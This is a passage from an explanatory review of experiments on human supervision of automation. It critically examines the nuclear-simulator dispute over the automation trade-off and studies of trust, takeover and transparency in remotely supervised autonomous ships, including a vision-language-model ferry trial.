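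People may also treat an AI system differently simply because it is AI. To isolate this effect, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and labelled the score as coming from a person or from AI. The work and the score were the same under both labels, so any difference in the experts' corrections must come from the label.

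The design would be easy to copy in a control room. Half the operators would see a bad manoeuvre presented as the software's proposal, and the other half would see the same manoeuvre presented as a colleague's. The experiment would also need some good manoeuvres, because an expert who distrusts everything looks like an excellent overseer when every score is wrong. In *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers told Monash University that people discussing AI in schools tend to assume that human oversight works instead of testing it.

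### From students to supervisors

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts. The researchers found no sign that experience changed the trade-off, but three experiments with experts were unlikely to reveal such an effect. Whether the results hold for professional crews is disputed.

Short experiments also cannot reproduce the loss of skill over years, which was part of what Bainbridge worried about. Parasuraman and colleagues' sessions added up to two hours. Lee's students trained for longer, needing almost ten sessions on average in the first replication before the main experiment began. Nobody in either study had years of skill to lose. When such participants do badly after a breakdown, they have probably lost track of the situation or never learned the manual task very well. A ship's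 officer who has watched software steer for three years may have lost skill as well.

The rarity of failures in good automation is the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. An experimenter who plants a fault every few minutes collects plenty of data, but the participants soon expect faults. A single fault at the end makes the surprise more realistic but provides only one observation per person. If five people in a group of 24 make the error, the estimated error rate is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 40%. Even then, the participants have waited only a few hours for the fault, while the shore operator may have gone months without seeing her software make a serious mistake.

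## Simulator studies with nuclear operators and the dispute they began

The nuclear industry can test professional crews on realistic faults without endangering anyone, because it already trains them in full-scope simulators, which connect a computer model of the whole plant to a complete control room. Licensed operators run the simulator as a crew, with procedures like those they use at work. When an experimenter makes a valve stick, the effects spread through the model much as they would through a real plant, so a crew may face several problems at once and have to work out which caused the others.

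These experiments are small because licensed crews are scarce. Many take place at HAMMLAB, a simulator laboratory in Halden, Norway. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's web page *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, one crew took part in studies there in 2022 and seven in 2023.

### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) used HAMMLAB data to test the routine-failure trade-off on professionals, and published the result in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). The data came from a 2002 experiment, according to their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The experiment's original purpose was not to test the trade-off.

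Eight crews of three licensed operators used a computerised procedure system, software that helps a crew carry out the steps of an operating procedure. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three in which the software did progressively more of the procedure.

Skraaning and Jamieson later described the scenario in a rejoinder to their critics. For about half an hour, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that every relief valve closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, so the procedure system could not continue to the next step. The best response was to close a block valve coupled to the stuck one. A disturbance then occurred elsewhere, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a condenser cooling pump, during which the plant depended on the relief system to stay safe. With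 a relief valve stuck open, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system again and called for the same response. The experimenters made four variants, with different valves and disturbances, and randomly assigned them to the four conditions.

The researchers measured response time, task performance and workload. They assessed situation awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, the operators rated from 1 to 6 how important each of eight plant readings had been. Plant experts had judged the same readings beforehand, and the score reflected how often the operator and the experts agreed.

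More automation had no detectable effect on response time, task performance or workload. Awareness scores rose with more automation, although the trade-off implies they should fall. The trend was significant (p = 0.01) and accounted for 30% of the variation.

The awareness result is less solid than these figures suggest. A test for a steady upward trend is narrower than a test for any difference among the four conditions, and the slides report the broader test as F(3, 63) = 2.68, p = 0.05. Differences among the conditions therefore account for about 11% of the variation. The 63 degrees of freedom imply that the analysis counted operators individually, since eight crews would give 21. Three people who share a control room and talk to each other are not independent observations, so the p-values are probably somewhat too low.

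### How much the other studies with professionals show

Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that the evidence for the trade-off comes from unrepresentative participants doing unrepresentative tasks. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and that two of these four gave military personnel tasks outside or only partly within their expertise. They tabulated the results of these four experiments beside those of the HAMMLAB experiment, and later added a second nuclear experiment, run on a French simulator. The values are again Kendall's τ, so 0 means no significant difference.

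| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military personnel, not expert in the task | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots | +1 | – | – |
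| Procedure automation, French simulator | Mostly engineers | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Procedure automation, HAMMLAB | Licensed crews | 0 | – | +1 |

The table does show little sign of the trade-off, but it has very little information about failures. Only two experiments have a value for return-to-manual performance. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment has none, and the table has no column for the harm it found from more automation. In a realistic simulator, a wrong aid hurt expert pilots' performance more when it also recommended what to do.

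The zeros are also weak evidence against the trade-off. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three in each condition. Metzger and Parasuraman's 20 controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14).

The experiment at the French simulator is the only one in the table that measured both sides of the trade-off and found the expected benefit in routine work. Greater automation of the procedures made routine performance more efficient, while failure performance, awareness and workload did not change. The degrees of freedom in its test statistic, F(2, 10), imply only six participants. Jamieson and Skraaning list them as licensed operators in their table but describe them on another slide as mostly engineers. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

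Two other Halden studies are part of the dispute. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators watched for failures. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of events, found 17 probable cases, and had plant experts examine them. They concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred, but the study did not compare this automation with a lower level.

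The other study weakens the idea of levels more than it weakens the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check how experts had classified six scenarios from 1998 as high or low in automation. They counted what controllers, protections and automatic programs did in each scenario and for how long. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. Experimenters can avoid this problem by varying one system, as the procedure experiments did, but that doesn't help anyone rate a whole control room.

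### Whether the automation failed

Four researchers, including Wickens and Onnasch, made five objections to the HAMMLAB experiment in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Three of the researchers had worked on the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

The most important objection is that the trade-off concerns failures of the automation itself, such as recommending a wrong step, but here a valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A working system that helps crews manage plant faults could well make them better at managing a stuck valve, so on this view there was no reason to expect more automation to do harm.

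Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the stuck valve stopped the procedure system from continuing, and that operators do not care whether the cause is inside or outside the software. Endsley rejects most of their other arguments but agrees with this one. René van Paassen and colleagues also agree, writing that operators see any loss of automation support as a failure of the automation.

Both sides have a point, because they are considering different failures. If ship four's rudder jams and its software reports that it cannot complete the turn, the operator has to take over the software's task, and she may do it badly because she is out of practice or has lost track of the situation. The HAMMLAB experiment is a fair test of that. It did not test whether operators notice a silent error, such as the missed wooden boat, and the first half-hour of each scenario even gave crews a chance to observe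 the fault. The results therefore have no bearing on complacency or on following wrong advice, for which there is better laboratory evidence.

Jamieson and Skraaning themselves also seem to have found the valve hard to classify. They listed the HAMMLAB result under routine performance in their 2018 table but called it failure performance in the 2019 article.

### The missing measure of routine work

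Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment measured only one side of the trade-off. The 2019 article states that the experiment included no measure of routine performance.

The central claim does not depend heavily on a measure of routine performance. If more automation does not hurt crews when something fails, there is no trade-off, however much it helps them the rest of the time. But such a measure could have shown whether the three automated versions really took over work. If they saved the crews little effort, the crews had no reason to lose track of what the plant was doing, and a null result was likely from the start. This is a real possibility, because workload did not fall. The French experiment offers some reassurance, since procedure automation helped there, but it had only six participants.

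### What the awareness questionnaire measured

Wickens and colleagues argue that IPAQ tests whether operators know which readings matter, when it should test whether they know what the readings currently are. An operator may know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They add that the questionnaire partly measures general knowledge of the plant.

The second complaint is weak because every crew worked under all four conditions, with about the same general knowledge in each. That knowledge could make the scores less sensitive, but it could not easily make them rise with automation.

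The complaint about current values is much stronger. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that no awareness measure is well validated for process control, that freezing a scenario to ask questions disturbs the crew, and that the stuck valve recurred throughout the scenario, so operators were not trying to recall an isolated event. They also object to a double standard, because the meta-analysis itself counted indirect signs of awareness. Even if all of this is true, a rating of importance does not measure what an operator knew at a given moment.

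The questionnaire's history provides little evidence that it measures awareness. Its designers wanted a cheap substitute for an eye-tracking measure, whose scores had correlated with an established test of awareness in two studies (r = −0.52 and −0.53, where the minus sign presumably means that the scales ran in opposite directions). Those correlations support the eye-tracking measure. For IPAQ itself, the slides mention only that its scores changed with the scenario in another Halden experiment.

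Endsley also objected that the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlap. Skraaning and Jamieson are right to reject this objection, because these intervals include stable differences between operators, and comparing each operator's own scores across conditions removes those differences. The rise in scores is probably real. It means that operators agreed more with experts, after the event, about which readings had mattered. A more automated procedure may have left them time to think about the plant, or the software's displays may have drawn their attention to the right readings. Neither would guarantee that they knew the valve was open when they needed to know it.

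### What the operators said

The operators reported worse cooperation with the procedure system and more serious difficulties with being out of the loop when there was more automation. These effects were large, accounting for 41% and 20% of the variation, respectively. Wickens and colleagues think the 2019 article gives these ratings too little weight, and ask why anyone would collect opinions and then discount them.

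Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the trade-off does not predict how operators perceive their cooperation with automation. They add that the ratings could also reflect unfamiliar software, a dislike of automation, or the experimenters' expectations. These cautions are reasonable, especially since the software was new to the crews. But IPAQ is also a questionnaire, and the same operators filled it in after the same scenarios. It is hard to see why a rise in its scores should be a main finding while a larger effect in the opposite direction in the cooperation ratings hardly counts.

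The most natural reading is that highly automated procedures made the work feel worse but the crews coped anyway. In another commentary, the psychologist Shayne Loft treats such ratings as a sign that experts know their own limits. If he is right, a harder scenario might have reduced performance even though this one did not, but the ratings cannot show that it would have.

### Eight crews and four similar faults

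Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in performance. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between conditions across crews. A much smaller effect could matter a great deal in a nuclear plant.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the statistical power may have been weak, though they call calculating power from existing results a questionable practice. Their better answer is a second analysis that added equivalent data from two more scenarios. It had a power of 0.94, and the effects of automation on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They complain, with some justification, that Endsley repeated the objection in 2024 without addressing this analysis.

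The new analysis makes a large effect unlikely, at least for this kind of fault. The smallest effect it excludes depends on the effect size assumed in the power calculation. A confidence interval around the difference between conditions would be more useful than the p-value of 0.78, which does not measure how close the conditions were. Loft recommends Bayesian statistics, which can weigh the evidence for no effect against the evidence for one. Skraaning and Jamieson worry that the result would depend on subjective starting assumptions. An equivalence test would avoid that. In such a test, researchers name the smallest loss that would matter, then test whether the data rule it out.

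Endsley's objection about order is harder to answer. Each crew met a stuck relief valve four times, so the failure could surprise them at most once. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that they randomised the order, and that many crews did not simply learn the solution, since some never found the block valve and some used it in one variant but were slow to use it in another. Randomising prevents any one condition from systematically getting the crews who had not yet seen the failure, although with eight crews it may do so only roughly, and a balanced order would have been easy to arrange. But it does not restore the surprise. Three-quarters of the data come from crews who had already seen a valve of this kind stick, so a drop in performance that occurs only the first time would be very hard to detect.

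Endsley also suggested that the crews had no competing tasks to distract them. The critics underestimate the simulator's demands here, since the crews had to diagnose and deal with several accumulating problems at once.

### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the valve led to another article, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), in which Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. A narrow definition covers only faults in the automation itself, so it leaves out the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. In those accidents, according to Skraaning's *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024), the automation worked as its designers intended but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. A broad definition covers any unexpected behaviour by the automation, so two researchers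 who both study "failure" may be studying different things.

Skraaning and Jamieson sorted automation failures into groups. An elementary failure is a loss of power, a programming error or a hardware fault in the automation, as when ship four's software crashes. A systemic failure comes from the way the automation fits into the larger system. Sensors may feed it false data, two automatic systems may work against each other, or the automation may operate outside the conditions its designers planned for. A human-automation interaction breakdown comes from a poor match between the design and its users, for example when the software enters a mode that the operator cannot see. They put operators' slips and misconceptions, such as setting the automation up wrongly, in a separate group.

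The wooden fishing boat is a good example of a systemic failure, because the software works as designed but cannot detect such vessels. Most experiments do not include failures of this kind. In one of the fifteen commentaries on the article, Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 automation failures from driving research and found only two studies with systemic failures. Loft criticised experiments, including his own, in which a fixed number of failures occur at random. Participants can then learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect a failure, whereas an experienced operator may know that it performs poorly in heavy rain.

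Among the other commentators, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a different classification, based on how people control their own actions. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argued that human factors specialists should concentrate instead on how displays convey what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warned that the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as researchers draw the boundary of the system more widely, and saw a parallel with the confusion over trust.

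Endsley mainly objected that the classification mixes causes with effects and that nobody has shown that people respond differently to its categories. Skraaning and Jamieson reject the first objection, since they never meant to model causes, but concede the second, which matters more to a test team. If operators respond the same way to a crashed program and a false sensor reading, the distinction matters to engineers but does not call for separate tests.

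Endsley and the authors also disagree about what the trade-off means. She takes it to mean that more automation makes serious trouble more likely, so a few experiments without the effect do not refute it. They take it as a universal prediction, which its supporters must either demonstrate in realistic settings or modify. Her version is more plausible, but no experiment could count against it without some statement of how much more likely the trouble becomes and under what conditions.

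### Later experiments

The question will affect more operators soon. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (2026) describes reactors whose operators will mostly supervise, getting few physical cues and relying heavily on displays.

No later experiment has settled the dispute. Qing Tao and colleagues (2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, and found that more automation improved performance and reduced mental workload. Situation awareness also fell, as the trade-off predicts, which is the opposite of the HAMMLAB result. The study does not show what happens when the procedure system itself goes wrong.

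*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (2025) compared software that waited for approval with software that acted unless the operator objected. The student participants reported more time pressure with the more automated version (28 out of 100, against 19) but no significant difference in overall workload. Like the HAMMLAB workload result, this is a reason to doubt that automation always makes the job feel easier.

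Research with licensed crews has often dealt with other questions. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, also by Skraaning and Jamieson, reports three full-scope simulator experiments on whether crews do better when they can see what the automation is doing. IFE has since set up a smaller laboratory, HAMMSAT, for experiments on systemic failures. Operators work there one at a time on a simulated small modular reactor. The automation may, for instance, hide a process fault or pursue its goals without detecting one. IFE's *EHPRG May 2025 detailed program* (2025) lists a talk on the second HAMMSAT experiment. The HAMMSAT experiments should help answer Endsley's objection that nobody has measured how people respond to such failures. But their stated purpose is to study the failures and possible remedies, and a test of the trade-off would also have to vary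 the degree of automation.

### An experiment that both sides could accept

An experiment that satisfied Jamieson and Skraaning would need licensed crews doing realistic work in a full-scope simulator. To satisfy Wickens and colleagues as well, it would have to automate the same function to at least three degrees and measure performance while everything worked. The experimenters would then need to introduce a fault in the automation itself, such as a procedure system that marks an unfinished step as complete, and separately a fault in the plant that stops the automation from continuing. If more automation did harm only with the first kind of fault, each side would have been right about the kind of failure it had in mind.

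To measure awareness, researchers would have to ask the crew about current values before the crew discovered the fault, and they could give IPAQ at the end. Stopping a scenario may disturb a crew, so SAGAT-style freezes might need separate runs. Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on the smallest loss of performance that matters. Otherwise they would probably argue about any null result, as they have about this one.

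Surprise is the hardest requirement to meet, because an experimenter can properly surprise a crew only once and so cannot test the same crew with every degree of automation. Comparing just two degrees, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, would take 26 crews in each group. At seven crews a year, HAMMLAB would need more than seven years to test all 52.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to get around the shortage by using novices for large experiments and then checking the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. This approach needs fewer experienced operators, but it can't settle a dispute about whether expertise makes a difference unless the check is large enough to detect a difference. A better source is probably the simulators where power companies already train their crews, which also provide data to the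 Halden project. If several companies added the same unannounced failure to one training session for each crew, they could gather 52 first reactions much sooner.

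## Simulator experiments and sea trials with autonomous ships

Very few people have ever worked as a remote ship operator, so researchers who study autonomous ships have mostly tested ship's officers, cadets, students and gamers instead, usually in a simulator and occasionally with a real boat. This shortage is more basic than the one in nuclear research, where researchers have trouble finding enough licensed crews.

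### The workstation ashore

The EU-funded MUNIN project (2012 to 2015) designed a control room for unmanned cargo ships. *Final Report* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes the operator's workstation. Its six screens show a sea chart, a radar picture, the weather, the ship's course and speed, a dashboard for one ship and an overview of all the ships. Six nautical officers helped to work out what an operator needs to know, and the designers sorted the resulting 145 items of information into nine groups. Each group has a flag that is green when things are normal, yellow when the operator's attention is needed and red when immediate action is needed.

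If everything goes to plan, the operator only monitors the ships all day. When a red flag appears, the operator silences the alarm, investigates, and can ask a supervisor for help. The supervisor can call in an engineer or a captain, who is legally responsible for the ships. For precise steering, the captain and the operator go to a separate room with ship-handling controls.

A flag changes colour when a value passes a set limit and the ship cannot correct it. If ship four had this system, all nine flags could have stayed green on the evening of the fishing boats.

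*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes remote control, where the operator steers in real time, from remote supervision. In the 100 studies it reviews, unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when an operator moves from supervision to control.

The operator has to make that move without the physical cues of a ship's bridge. Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam (2022), in *Future of Maritime Autonomy*, asked 60 navigation students what they expected to miss ashore. They mentioned sound, smell and feel, and being able to walk over and check the engine or cargo. Many doubted that sensors would be an accurate replacement.

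Operators seem to need more than a copy of a ship's bridge to monitor ships well from shore. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six participants monitored simulated unmanned cargo ships with a prototype built on a complete bridge system. They still had problems with perception and awareness, even though the researchers assumed the technical components were reliable.

Palbar Misas and colleagues also tested how well the students noticed false information. In a full-bridge simulator, groups of students sailed past Land's End while the researchers shifted the ship's satellite position by 300 metres every two minutes. The groups took eight minutes on average to notice, by which time the position was 1.2 kilometres out. The error was visible on the screen because the radar image of the coast no longer matched the chart. Before the exercise, 82.5% of the students had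 said that they trusted their navigation systems only slightly, yet they evidently did not check them very often. More experienced officers might have compared the instruments sooner.

### How control changes hands

In a handover, the software detects a problem and prompts the operator to take control of the ship. In a takeover, the operator detects the problem and takes control unprompted. The missed fishing boat requires a takeover, which is harder because no alarm shows her where to look.

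*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on inland vessels that suggests takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. It also cites a survey about conventional merchant ships, in which the estimates ran to minutes, including the walk to the controls. Rødseth and Wennersberg expect an operator ashore to need less than a minute. This lies between the other two estimates and is plausible if the operator is already looking at the right ship.

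The controls can add a delay of their own. Christensen and colleagues used a small research ferry whose software and joystick can both command the thrusters. Their system blends the two commands:

$$\tau_d = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_m + (0.5 + 0.5\alpha)\,\tau_h$$

Here $\tau_m$ is the software's force command, $\tau_h$ is the operator's, and $\tau_d$ is the command the thrusters receive. When the operator pushes the joystick past a threshold, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over a fixed transition time. At 0 the thrusters receive the software's command plus half of the operator's, and at 1 they receive only the operator's.

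Suppose the software pushes left with a force of 10 and the operator pushes right with 10. The net force is at first 5 to the left. It reaches zero when $\alpha$ is one third and points right only once $\alpha$ rises further. The system also lowers $\alpha$ again some time after she releases the joystick, so the software gradually takes back control without a command from her. Both features make steering smooth, but an operator who does not know about them could easily misjudge who is in control.

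### The Delft experiment on trust

In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (2025), Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues from Delft and Wuhan studied how trust changes during a single encounter between ships. Their 26 participants were captains, officers and pilots, half of them with more than eight years at sea. The participants watched a simulated 225-metre bulk carrier meet a container ship approaching from its starboard (right) side. The researchers told them that the bulk carrier was autonomous, but a hidden, experienced ship operator was steering it according to a script.

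Under the collision regulations, the bulk carrier had to give way, normally by turning to starboard. In one run it did so at the usual time. In another it turned to port, against the rules. In two further runs it turned to starboard either early or at the last feasible moment. Participants could not intervene, and no run ended in a collision.

After each run, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 for five stages: the start, routine navigation, the decision to avoid the other ship, the manoeuvre itself, and the end. Trust rose slightly during routine navigation, fell at the decision stage, stayed low during the manoeuvre and partly recovered at the end. The fall was statistically significant but small. All five averages lay between 3.62 and 3.94, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5.

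The direction of the turn had a clearer effect on trust, which was higher when the ship turned to starboard at the usual time than when it turned to port (p < 0.001), although both turns worked. Participants were judging the process as well as the result, which is sensible because a ship that breaks the rules safely once may not do so safely the next time. Song and colleagues also conclude that early and last-minute turns lowered trust, but they give a p-value only for the comparison between port and starboard.

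The timing of the ratings is a serious weakness. Every run began in the same way, so the turn to port should have reduced trust only from the decision onwards. The analysis found no such pattern (p = 0.725 for the interaction between stage and manoeuvre). The effect may have been too small to detect with 26 people. But participants rated all five stages after the run, when they already knew what the ship had done, and this may have affected how they remembered their trust at the start.

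Individual differences were large. The stage, the manoeuvre and the participants' backgrounds together explained about 34% of the variation in trust, and adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 77%. Participants with less than five years' experience had high and steady trust, but there were only five of them. Song and colleagues also report that trust fell most sharply among people under 30, but the youngest participant was 29, so everyone in this group must have been 29.

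Five further questions covered dependability, predictability, similarity to a trained human, faith in future performance, and safety. The first four formed one factor, which Song and colleagues call system competence, and safety formed another. They interpret the two factors as dimensions of trust. However, the safety question asked how unsafe participants felt, so a high rating was unfavorable, while high ratings on the other four were favorable. The split could therefore come from the wording, like the possible split between positive and negative statements in the scale by Jian and colleagues.

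### Predicting trust with a Bayesian network

Song and colleagues used the ratings to build a Bayesian network, a model in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables directly before it. They sorted trust into low (1 or 2), medium (3 to 5) and high (6 or 7). With $T_1$ to $T_5$ for trust at the five stages, the network's structure amounts to

$$P(T_1,\ldots,T_5) = P(T_1\mid a,e,v)\;P(T_2\mid T_1)\;P(T_3\mid T_2,s,m)\;P(T_4\mid T_3)\;P(T_5\mid T_4,c,f)$$

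for a person of age $a$ and experience $e$ who is used to vessel type $v$, watching a turn in direction $s$ with timing $m$. The last two letters stand for how competent the system seemed ($c$) and how safe the person felt ($f$). Each stage depends directly only on the one before it, so initial trust can affect final trust only by way of the stages in between.

In an invented example, 30% of observers have low trust at the decision, 50% have medium trust and 20% have high trust. If their chances of having low trust during the manoeuvre are 80%, 10% and 5% respectively, the network predicts low trust for $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 30\%$ of observers at that stage.

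From the real data, the network predicts low trust for 33% of observers during a turn to port and for 27% at the end of the encounter. High trust during the manoeuvre is most common, at 28%, for a starboard turn at the usual time. Medium trust is the most common level in every condition, as expected, since it covers three of the seven points on the scale and the averages lie within it.

The network has too little data to predict an individual's trust reliably. Three age groups, three levels of experience and three vessel types give 27 combinations for initial trust, more than the number of participants. Final trust also has 27 combinations, and if every participant watched all four runs, there were 104 observations, or about four per combination. No participant saw an early or last-minute turn to port, so there is no data to support a prediction for either. Song and colleagues found that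 perceived competence had the greatest influence on high final trust, but the questions measuring competence included how far participants could count on the ship to avoid collisions, which is almost the same as asking about trust.

The network summarizes how these 26 people answered, and Song and colleagues leave its validation to future work. It cannot predict whether a supervisor will step in, because no participant had the opportunity to intervene.

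### Taking over one ship or three

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, let 32 gamers and navigators intervene. Each participant monitored a simulation for 5 or 30 minutes, supervised one vessel or three, and had 20 or 60 seconds to respond to a critical event. Only some had a decision support system. Everyone completed a handover and then a takeover.

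Performance was worse with three vessels, with less time, and without decision support. Half an hour of monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall, though both seemed to bring useful skills.

The result for three vessels is the most relevant to the shore operator, who oversees six. It gives some reason to doubt that extra screens or alarms can fully make up for divided attention, though the experiment did not test six ships with better equipment. The effect of time is consistent with takeovers often needing more than 20 seconds.

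The similarity between gamers and navigators is less conclusive. With 16 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or more, so navigators could easily have a smaller advantage that matters at sea. The minor effect of boredom over thirty minutes may not hold for a real watch of several hours. Because the handover always came first, participants had reason to expect trouble by the time they had to detect an event themselves.

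### Showing the software's reasoning

Supervisors might respond better if they could see why the software chose a manoeuvre. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They tested how the amount of reasoning the system showed affected situation awareness, workload and task performance, and whether the complexity of the situation mattered.

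They measured workload because an explanation takes time to read. If ship four's display shows which vessels the software is avoiding and which rule it is applying, the operator can check the plan without working everything out herself. But she may have to do this for six ships, and a complicated encounter needs a longer explanation when she has less time to read it. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, draws on a literature review and several studies and concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision.

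That conclusion is reasonable, but a prerequisite can still be insufficient. If the software has missed the wooden boat, its explanation may be sound but cover only how to avoid other objects. A display that marks each detected object would be more useful here, since the operator could compare the marks with the camera picture and notice an unmarked boat. Van de Merwe, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, points out that remote supervision assumes people can perceive and understand the information they receive. An operator supervising six ships also has to be looking at the right one when the software misses something.

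### Five people and a real ferry

Christensen and colleagues saw some of the drawbacks of explanations in a sea trial. Their five-metre ferry, milliAmpere1, sailed in a harbour basin while participants watched from a control room. The ferry ran software built around a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. When something unfamiliar appeared, the model was supposed to choose one short, cautious manoeuvre, or stop, until a person took over.

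Each participant imagined being a captain responsible for ten ferries. The unfamiliar object was a diver's flag on a blue buoy, which can mean people are in the water. The researchers raised the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path and explain it. The researchers then brought the participant to the controls, with instructions to assess the situation, take over with the joystick and steer to the nearest dock.

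All five participants identified the hazard to some extent, took over safely and reached the dock. However, they found the explanation too long to read when they had to act, and it was on a different screen from the map. Those who watched the camera missed information on the map, and those who watched the map missed changes in the scene. Several wanted the planned path and the hazard drawn on the camera picture. Some found it stressful to follow the cameras, text and map together, while others ignored the text.

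All five participants succeeded, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 48%. That estimate applies only to similar people doing a similar task. Three of the five had never driven a boat, none had driven one remotely, and the ferry was moving at about one knot. The researchers also told everyone to take over, so the trial cannot show whether they would have noticed the hazard or decided to intervene.

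A trial this small can show that the equipment works together on the water and that the display has certain problems. If several of the five people miss the same information, designers have good reason to move it before they pay for a larger experiment. Christensen and colleagues make similarly modest claims, calling the trial a proof of concept and its findings on the display formative.

### How other ships react

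The shore operator's software must also handle encounters with crews who may treat her ships differently from ordinary ones. In *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels*, Conceição, Sousa and colleagues (2023) presented six encounters to 110 people, mostly cadets and officers of the Portuguese Navy. They described the other vessel as manned, unmanned or of unknown type, and explained the applicable rule just before each case. Participants stated how they would change course and speed. Another 33 people handled similar encounters in a simulator game.

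In the simulator, participants tended to pass closer to manned vessels than to unmanned or unknown ones, although the same rule applied to all three. Little of this caution could have been predicted from their questionnaire answers. Their average confidence in autonomous ships was slightly favourable, at 3.2 out of 5, and there was no detectable difference in behaviour between those with high and low confidence.

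Most of the differences between vessel types were not statistically significant. Conceição and colleagues mention a few that were, but they examined three measures of each decision in six cases, and eighteen independent tests would have a 60% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The tendency toward wider passing distances is therefore plausible but needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment.

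If the tendency is real, it could affect both safety and trust. A wider gap normally improves safety, but if a fishing skipper makes an unusual turn to get away from ship four, the ship's software might not predict it. The shore operator might then lose trust in the software even though it had worked correctly.

### Lynch's work on decisions in human-machine teams

Most of these experiments vary one or two factors at a time. In her University of Southampton doctoral thesis, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) tried to map everything that shapes a remote operator's decisions. Her literature review identified seven connected factors: decision support, trust, transparency, teams, the division of tasks, accountability and situation awareness.

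She then interviewed operators of uncrewed vessels about their decisions and their trust. The method sorts answers into the state of the world, the operators' actions, and the mental patterns they bring from experience. Key factors in their trust included what the displays showed, the condition of the technology, their own monitoring of the system, and their direct past experience. The last factor is a problem for a new profession, because most recruits will have plenty of experience with ships but none supervising them from shore.

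Lynch's design and training principles cover four needs: learning what to expect of the automation, supporting the supervisor's role, making digital information easier to process, and dealing with faults and recovering the vessel. Practising only normal operation would leave many of these needs unmet.

In another study, she broke an environmental survey by an uncrewed vessel into steps and predicted which errors the control room's design could cause at each one. Designers can do this before a control room exists, which is an advantage over an experiment. But a list of possible errors does not show how often people will make them, or whether a proposed remedy works.

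Lynch also developed a set of behavioural markers, observable actions an assessor can use to rate a team. They cover nine areas: communication, decision-making, leadership, monitoring each other's performance, backing each other up, adaptability, situation awareness, shared understanding and trust. Unusually, she wrote markers for the machine as well as the people. This makes sense for the shore operator's team, since the operator may fail to respond because the software did not give her some piece of information.

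### Can one operator watch six ships?

The figure of six ships per operator has appeared in plans for remote operations centres since at least the MUNIN project, which also assumed one supervisor, one captain and one engineer for every 30 ships. According to *Remote Operation Centres for Autonomous Ships*, a summary of later papers by Porathe, the operator would spend about ten minutes "virtually onboard" each ship, checking its progress, traffic, systems and weather, and so would visit every ship about once an hour. This plan is for quiet passages in the open ocean, and the operator would supervise fewer ships in busier waters.

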